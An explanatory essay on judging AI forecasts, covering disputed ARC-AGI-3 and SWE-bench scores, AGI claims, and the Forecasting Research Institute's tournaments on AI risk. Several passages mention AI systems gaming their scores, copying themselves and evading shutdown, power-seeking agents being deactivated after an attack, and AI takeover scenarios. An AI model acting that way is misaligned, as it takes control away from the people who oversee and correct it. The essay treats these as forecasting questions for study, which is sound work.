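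Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work, although the two companies already had a joint business group. The choice worried some evaluators. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business.

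Anthropic has since given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it thought the removal was justified, so novices can learn an independent reader's view of the removal even though they can't see the material.

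## What happens when the losing side disputes the result of a forecast?

The side whose forecast failed can argue that the result doesn't count, even when everyone can see it. Suppose a sceptic predicts that no AI will score above 50 per cent on a certain test this year. One scores 60 per cent, and the sceptic replies that the test was too easy. This may be *goalpost shifting*, which means changing what counts as success or failure after the result is in. It may also be an honest revision, since people often discover a test's flaws only when somebody passes it.

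A novice usually can't judge whether the test was too easy, but can check whether the sceptic stated the new standard before the next result, when it could still go against them. They can also check whether the sceptic applies the standard equally to results they like and records that their original prediction failed. A sceptic who does all this has improved the test, but their original prediction still counts as wrong.

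### One model with two scores

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a test named ARC-AGI-3. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The test consists of puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares, and nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human took by the number the player took, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent.

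The best AI at release scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation advertised a human score of 100 per cent, which meant only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game had finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, sends back its moves and determines how much it can remember. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of long games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with that harness, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that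 harnesses built for the test were not allowed, but that general settings open to every customer were fair if testers reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, five weeks after OpenAI's complaint, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's settings. Astra could have got the lower score by taking about 26 per cent more moves than the human on every level, or by failing some levels. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that there is almost no room for a higher score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

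OpenAI stated its objection before the public saw Astra's score, but didn't apply it evenly. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9 per cent, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 and Sol at 7.8. The last two scores come from the standard harness, and only a footnote mentions that Astra ran with different settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7 against 7.8. TNW adds that its own launch story had made the unfair comparison, and a novice should look for admissions like this.

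ARC Prize did better, though not perfectly. It says it made clear at launch that a saturated test wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) contains no such caveat, and Semafor reported that, according to the foundation, the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrived. However, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, who designed games for the test, as saying before Astra that saturation "doesn't mean we have AGI", while failure would show that we don't. Willison records that Chollet said much the same about the first ARC test in 2024. The caveat therefore predates Astra, although the publicity made bolder claims. ARC Prize also volunteers that one of its own predictions was wrong. It had expected AIs to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve, but Astra needed fewer than the human baseline on 96 per cent of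 levels.

Anyone who bet in April that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 this year now faces a dispute over whether Astra has done so. According to the paper, an AI would beat the test by matching human efficiency on private games it hadn't seen before, and official scores would use no harness beyond the plain interface. But ARC Prize now publishes results both with and without a harness, and labels them. Anyone who bet that no AI would reach 50 per cent, though, has lost under either setup. A novice can avoid many of these disputes by scoring forecasts that come out the same under either version of the rules.

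### When the test is faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software repairs. OpenAI audited 138 that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair and rejected others that worked. Another problem's description mentioned one bug, but its tests checked repairs to three.

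That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that had not been trained on the answers might struggle to score above 84 per cent. *AI 2027* wrongly forecast a score of 85 per cent on this benchmark for mid-2025. The forecasters could now say that this score was nearly impossible. To do so fairly, they would have to leave the miss on their record and be suspicious of any later model that scored above 84 per cent, because its training data might have included the answers.

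OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured much and told developers to switch to another, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI mentions its earlier recommendation in the same report, so readers can see the mistake. In the first audit, the engineers looked only at problems o3 often failed, so they could find checks that rejected good work but were unlikely to find checks that let bad work through. A company that sells coding models also has less reason to look for the second kind, because they inflate its models' scores.

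### Has AGI arrived?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's test of such work.

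Three days later Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is right that nobody can score a claim like this. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

Marcus faces an accusation too. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester, says that he helped develop a definition of AGI and then shifted to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. If Forrester means the bet Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, the ten requirements are older than the definition, which appeared in October 2025. He would then be holding Astra to a standard he had set long before Astra existed.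 Having two standards is still a problem, because he can cite whichever one a new model fails.

In that bet, Marcus predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not manage eight of ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-level discoveries. One task is to learn an unfamiliar video game within hours and solve new puzzles in it. Astra's scores suggest that he may lose on that task, as does OpenAI's example of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. These results don't show that AI can make Nobel-level discoveries, and the bet still has a year to run.

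His wider claims are harder to score. In December 2025 he argued that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). After the launch he conceded that Astra was impressive and apparently "a genuine advance", in a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*. But he also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the world, which he had campaigned for for nearly a decade.

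ARC Prize saw Astra write itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, such as an instruction to extend one part of a mechanism and retract another. This supports Marcus if he claimed only that AI would need symbols, but it may count against him if he claimed that language models couldn't learn to use symbols without purpose-built symbolic machinery. A novice would need a passage from before September 2026 in which he made clear which claim he meant.

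### Does anything a machine can do stop counting?

Someone who loses a forecast about AI could keep raising the standard for intelligence and never concede. AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. A line usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. The ARC tests could be an example. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5 per cent on the first one. Chollet called this surprising and said that all intuitions about AI would need updating, but he also said that o3 wasn't AGI (quoted in Willison 2024). Harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation is now considering what the next generation should test. Its paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

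The reply is that software can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all its public games by replaying human moves. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. While solving an earlier ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the code for colours in ARC's files without being given it, so its training data very probably included ARC puzzles.

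A doubter who makes this reply should be able to name something the model will fail. The replay program would fail on any new game. Replay doesn't explain Astra's scores, which it earned on games that ARC Prize keeps private. But Fast Company Middle East quotes Chollet's condition that an AI should solve the test "without training on millions of games". OpenAI says that its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't tell from that which games Astra practised on. A doubter who thinks the score came from practice on similar games could record a prediction now that Astra will do much worse on a new kind of test.

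### Dates that move

The worried side also revises its forecasts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, for example, moved their date for automated coding later and then earlier. Forecasters should change a date when the evidence changes, so revision alone isn't goalpost shifting, but someone with many dated forecasts can later point to whichever came closest. If the event happens in mid-2028, the estimate Kokotajlo made in 2026 will look perfect, but his previous one, late 2029, will have been more than a year too late. A fair score would average all the versions, weighted by how long each one stood.

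The event being forecast also has to stay the same. *AI 2027* described a "superhuman coder", much faster and cheaper than the best engineers, while the later updates give dates for an "automated coder" that could replace a company's whole programming staff. These overlap, but a difference between their dates may partly reflect the different definitions as well as a change of mind.

Kokotajlo's team publishes its revisions with dates and has recorded many of its misses. It is less clear whether the team looks as hard for errors in its successful forecasts as in its misses. It found an error in its published time-horizon graph, and the correction turned a miss into a near-perfect forecast. The timing gives more reason to doubt Yudkowsky's 2024 note about what his parable of the wishes had meant, because he added it after language models had made the other reading look bad.

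A question on the forecasting site Metaculus has the opposite problem, because its wording stayed fixed while the technology changed. It asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and the expected date has at times moved later while models improved. To count, a single system must pass for human in a demanding typed conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, outscore three quarters of students on an American school mathematics test, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

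The mathematics is now easy for leading models. But the rules allow fewer than ten of those school tests in the training data, and data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more. The conversation standard comes from a contest that no longer runs. Forecasters may therefore choose a later date because they doubt that anyone will soon arrange a valid attempt, even if they think AI is advancing quickly. Fixed rules stopped either side from changing the criteria, but a novice can no longer learn much about AI's ability from the date.

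### Who should settle the question?

Written criteria help only if people follow them. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs it published cost more than $17,000, and one cost nearly $50,000. The policy also describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder than the private ones used for leading models, but doesn't mention that the foundation's earlier paper called them easier. Developers also change their pages. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI altered five results in its launch post after publishing it, and that at least one later returned to its original value. A good question therefore specifies which page will settle it and when to read that page.

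Betting on a forecast forces two people to agree on its wording and makes it embarrassing for the loser to deny the result. But a bet settles only the claim as worded, and a bet that humanity will die out can't be collected because the winner would be dead.

A neutral judge can decide cases that the forecast's wording doesn't cover. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods, but they don't review every result. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors. It says they have no influence over testing, but a novice has to take this partly on trust.

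If nobody can write adequate criteria for AGI, the organisers of a forecast can count it as having arrived when most members of a named panel say it has. Forecasters are then predicting people's opinions as well as the technology. Suppose four of nine members would never accept that a machine has general intelligence, and four already think one has. The ninth member then decides the result alone. In September 2026, a panel with Brockman and Huang on it would have voted very differently from one with Marcus and Chollet, although all four had seen the same scores. The organisers should at least choose the panel before the forecasts come in and leave out anyone who has made a forecast.

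## Does accuracy about present systems earn trust about superhuman AI?

Suppose the two sides agreed on every score, and one forecaster had been right about today's AI far more often than anyone else. A novice would have less reason to trust that person about machines much more capable than people if those forecasts depended on different principles. Goldman's residents of Santa Fe trusted their astronomer about future eclipses, which follow from the same laws of motion as past ones. Her record would be much weaker evidence for a forecast of when the sun will burn out, because that depends on nuclear physics.

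Accurate predictions about present systems earn trust about a later event only if whatever made them come true would also produce that event. Someone who predicted that training by reward would teach models to game their scores has earned some trust about future models that developers train the same way. But whether such models could defeat every attempt to switch them off also depends on computer security and on how companies and governments react.

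The record also needs many successes that don't share a single cause, more than most people would guess. Imagine 100 questions about events that each have exactly a 50 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster answers 50 per cent every time, while a worse one answers 40 per cent on some questions and 60 per cent on others. The worse forecaster still gets the better Brier score if at least 56 of the events go the way they leaned, which has a chance of about 14 per cent. Among 50 such forecasters, about seven would beat the perfect one.

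*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) studies models of prediction tournaments and concludes that 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. Longer records can reveal skill. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, have stayed accurate for two years in a row across hundreds of such questions. Hardly anyone has 100 settled forecasts about AI. A forecaster's record must also include the misses, which most forecasters leave for others to find.

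### A tournament about the end of the world

The largest test of the inference so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone. Later, their groups read other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise their own forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded people for predicting each other's answers, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to award prizes for accuracy.

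The groups disagreed most about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

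| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts forecast better on all four benchmarks. The likelihood ratio in their favour is between 2 and 4 on each. Multiplying the four ratios would greatly overstate the evidence, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than nearly everybody expected.

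The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, though the experts on AI and on climate weren't necessarily the same people.

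Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and chance could explain the small difference. That fits *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review that found it unclear whether general forecasters outperform experts in the experts' own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

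Individual participants in the tournament couldn't beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Extending a trend requires no view about extinction, so people can build a good short-term record with a method that gives them no information about that danger.

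### Do the best forecasters fear AI more?

FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants held different beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That result undermines a popular argument among the unworried, that we should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent because superforecasters have proven records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which first published the tournament's results, reported that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. So far, the participants who were best at predicting actual events show no such pattern, so neither side can cite the best forecasters as support.

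Forecasting skill may still be relevant to the long-run question despite this result, because 38 questions measure skill badly. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that luck explains three quarters of the variation in people's scores. A true correlation of 0.5 between skill and fear of AI would then appear as about 0.25, which FRI would probably have noticed. But a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.125, which chance could easily produce.

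The questions also gave skilled forecasters little chance to stand out. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the simple rules did so well. Only a few were about AI, and the four benchmarks mostly rose together. Those questions were too few and too alike to rank 169 people by their foresight about AI, and ranking them by their forecasts of hydrogen prices doesn't seem a good substitute.

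The beliefs about extinction may be unreliable too. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect but admitted its size had surprised the staff.

The experts may also have been an unusual sample. One reader of FRI's announcement noted that 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another reader noted that about 42 per cent of the experts, but 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common.

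### Twenty-two people look for a question that would change their minds

In April and May 2023, FRI tried a different approach with a smaller group. It recruited 11 participants from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. It matched them with 11 AI safety researchers and others whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The two groups looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the danger by 2100.

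Over eight weeks, pairs of opponents met by video every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. From about 250 ideas, Rosenberg and colleagues chose 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes each and developed four into questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened. "Catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

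The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the unworried group's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI from governments and the public, not the debate. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. People resist changing their minds in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, only about 34 per cent clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

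The table gives the groups' median answers on four possible cruxes. (Because they are medians, the numbers in a row don't always fit together exactly.)

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried / unworried | Catastrophe risk if it happens | Catastrophe risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
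| A developer tries to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 18% / 0.12% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show instrumental convergence in different kinds of AI | 65% / 14% | 21% / 0.15% | 21% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 24% / 0.1% |

The METR question was one of the best cruxes anyone found. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent. The effect is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't also expect a 10 per cent chance of soon raising that estimate above 1 per cent. That chance alone would imply a risk of more than 0.1 per cent today. This person must therefore think that any result that would alarm them is unlikely.

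A result can also show who forecasts better without changing either side's view of catastrophe. The groups disagreed sharply about whether four studies would show instrumental convergence, but neither would have changed its estimate of the danger much after seeing them. A novice should respond differently, because the studies would favour the worried group by a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, and their absence would favour the other group by about 2.5. The participants were judging what the studies would mean within their own view of AI, while a novice has no such view and gets some evidence about which group to listen to.

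The fourth row shows how differently the groups treated theory. Both gave an agreed solution a 5 per cent chance, but it would have greatly reassured the worried group and not reassured the unworried group at all. Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These were superforecasters for the unworried group and five named AI safety researchers for the worried group.

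### What divided them instead

The worried and unworried groups mostly agreed that AI would become very capable. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the unworried group's was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

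The two groups gave fairly similar chances of some severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, over the next thousand years. The worried group put it at 40 per cent and the unworried group at 30 per cent. So "unworried" describes the second group's view of this century better than its view of AI in general, and one of its members wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

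Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap between the two groups to different starting points. The unworried group started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

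Participants and readers debated the worried side's reliance on long arguments about the future in the comments under FRI's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts in the unworried group, thought the worried side had to rely on such arguments because it was predicting a break with history. David Mathers, a superforecaster who hadn't taken part, replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. He thought it was a bad sign for such an argument if it failed to persuade careful people with good track records after many hours.

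Alex Lawsen, who had taken part, objected that FRI had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed with the worried group. Their records also came from geopolitical questions with answers due within months, and he said that several people in the worried group had records as good or better. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the claim that the unworried group had earned more trust. Sanders still thought it informative that so much debate hadn't moved the unworried group at all, since its members could have started with low estimates of the risk and then found flaws in their early reasoning.

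The headline numbers also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected, because AIs in control might keep many people alive. The two groups were still far apart when FRI asked about the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The worried group put the probability at 32 per cent and the unworried group at 1 per cent.

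### Should Yudkowsky's old mistakes count against him?

The tournament compared groups, but novices usually meet one persuasive person at a time. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more than the view of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He offered six examples:

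- In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would probably wipe out humanity.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In his debate with Hanson, he was very confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly and without much computing power.
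- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.
- Later he relied on a mathematical argument about how rational agents must behave, which several researchers have since criticised.
- He hasn't publicly acknowledged this mixed record, as far as Garfinkel knows.

Garfinkel calls these examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He defends the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He also admits that he hadn't fully read some of the texts, and thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that he will eventually want to correct something.

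A novice can check only the first two examples without help, since neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived by 2010. The debate with Hanson is harder to score, and the fourth and fifth examples count as mistakes only if Garfinkel's criticisms are correct, which a novice can't judge. Garfinkel concedes that the nanotechnology example is old, but it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present forecast about AI. Both are confident, unusual predictions that a new technology will soon kill everyone. The earlier prediction is some evidence about how far to trust Yudkowsky when he says he is nearly certain, though not about how AI works.

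The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who open up new subjects. He argued that most people with cleaner records never made big claims that could have failed. Yudkowsky helped invent the arguments about AI risk when hardly anyone else was thinking about them, and many people have since moved towards his views. Ngo considered that better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

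Garfinkel answered that being unusually innovative is different from giving unusually reliable probabilities, and having been early is evidence only of innovation. Selection can also favour a pioneer, because many people have announced strange new dangers and we remember mainly those whose subject became important. Ngo is right that Garfinkel's list makes people who said little look better than they are, but a novice can't tell which of these distortions is larger.

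Ngo would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and then give the result a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30 per cent of the weight produces an estimate of about 20 per cent, twice everyone else's figure.

Another commenter objected that exact probabilities matter more than Ngo allows. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000. Someone who puts the danger below 50 per cent would discount that work by less than half.

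Garfinkel and Ngo agree that people should read the arguments instead of relying only on reputations. That is good advice for someone who can learn enough to assess the arguments, but a novice who can't must still decide whom to trust.

### How far can a good record reach?

The best argument for extending trust is that some forecasters have already predicted systems very different from the ones they knew. Kokotajlo did this in his 2021 story about 2026, and METR's time horizon has grown several hundredfold since GPT-4. If someone's account of how training shapes behaviour stays accurate through changes that large, we have some reason to expect it to hold through the next one, and superhuman AI could be one or several more such changes.

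The best argument against extending this trust is that the step to superhuman AI may not resemble earlier ones. Bostrom and Soares expect an AI's behaviour to change once it is strong enough, so their own theories imply that correct predictions about weaker systems are a poor guide to who is right about superhuman ones. The same objection applies to unworried people who correctly predicted that developers would fix today's faults.

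Time is also a problem, because most research on forecasting covers questions that are resolved within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts did better than simple extrapolation over 25 years, at least on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than over the first two years. Nobody yet knows how much accuracy remains over longer periods.

The case that accuracy carries over seems stronger than the case against it for the next few generations of models, but weaker for the probability of catastrophe. A good record in a narrow area can still shift the estimated probability of catastrophe a little. Suppose a novice starts by giving equal weight to FRI's two groups, which produces an estimate of about 10 per cent. Suppose also that the worried group gave four times as much probability as the other group to what happens by 2030. If that success carried over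 completely, the novice's estimate would rise to about 16 per cent. If there were only a one-in-four chance that it carried over, the estimate would rise to about 12 per cent. The same success by the unworried group would lower it to about 4 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second.

### Which questions due by 2030 would help?

Many of the tournament's remaining questions come due in 2030, including ones on American spending on computer research, the share of adults in the workforce in rich countries and the date of the first advanced AI. The answers should show who understands the speed of progress and its economic effects, but they have little to do with whether AI would seek power. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent, which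 makes it a sharp test of their forecasts, but the answer depends on one philosopher's judgement.

The METR question from the smaller study is more useful, because it concerns abilities that a takeover would need and because the groups' forecasts differed by a factor of 25. But even the forecast that a novice would score is rather unstable, since the worried group's median was 40 per cent instead of 25 per cent when it answered a nearly identical version in ten minutes. An AI can also have these abilities without any inclination to use them.

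The question about disabling an AI that seeks power comes closer to testing inclination, and OpenAI may already have settled it by deactivating the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. If that counts, it favours the worried group by a ratio of 6. But Herbie Bradley would deny that the agents were seeking power in the relevant sense, and the model's price isn't public. The groups' answers suggest that a yes answer would leave them further apart, at 30 and 0.2 per cent.

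Forecasters could also test directly whether accuracy about one generation of AI models carries over to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to extend the resulting scores to distant questions. To start, the same people could predict how several successive generations of models will behave, including whether the models resist shutdown and whether earlier fixes still work. If the people who did best on one generation did no better than average on the next, a novice would have little reason to trust their predictions about far more capable machines.
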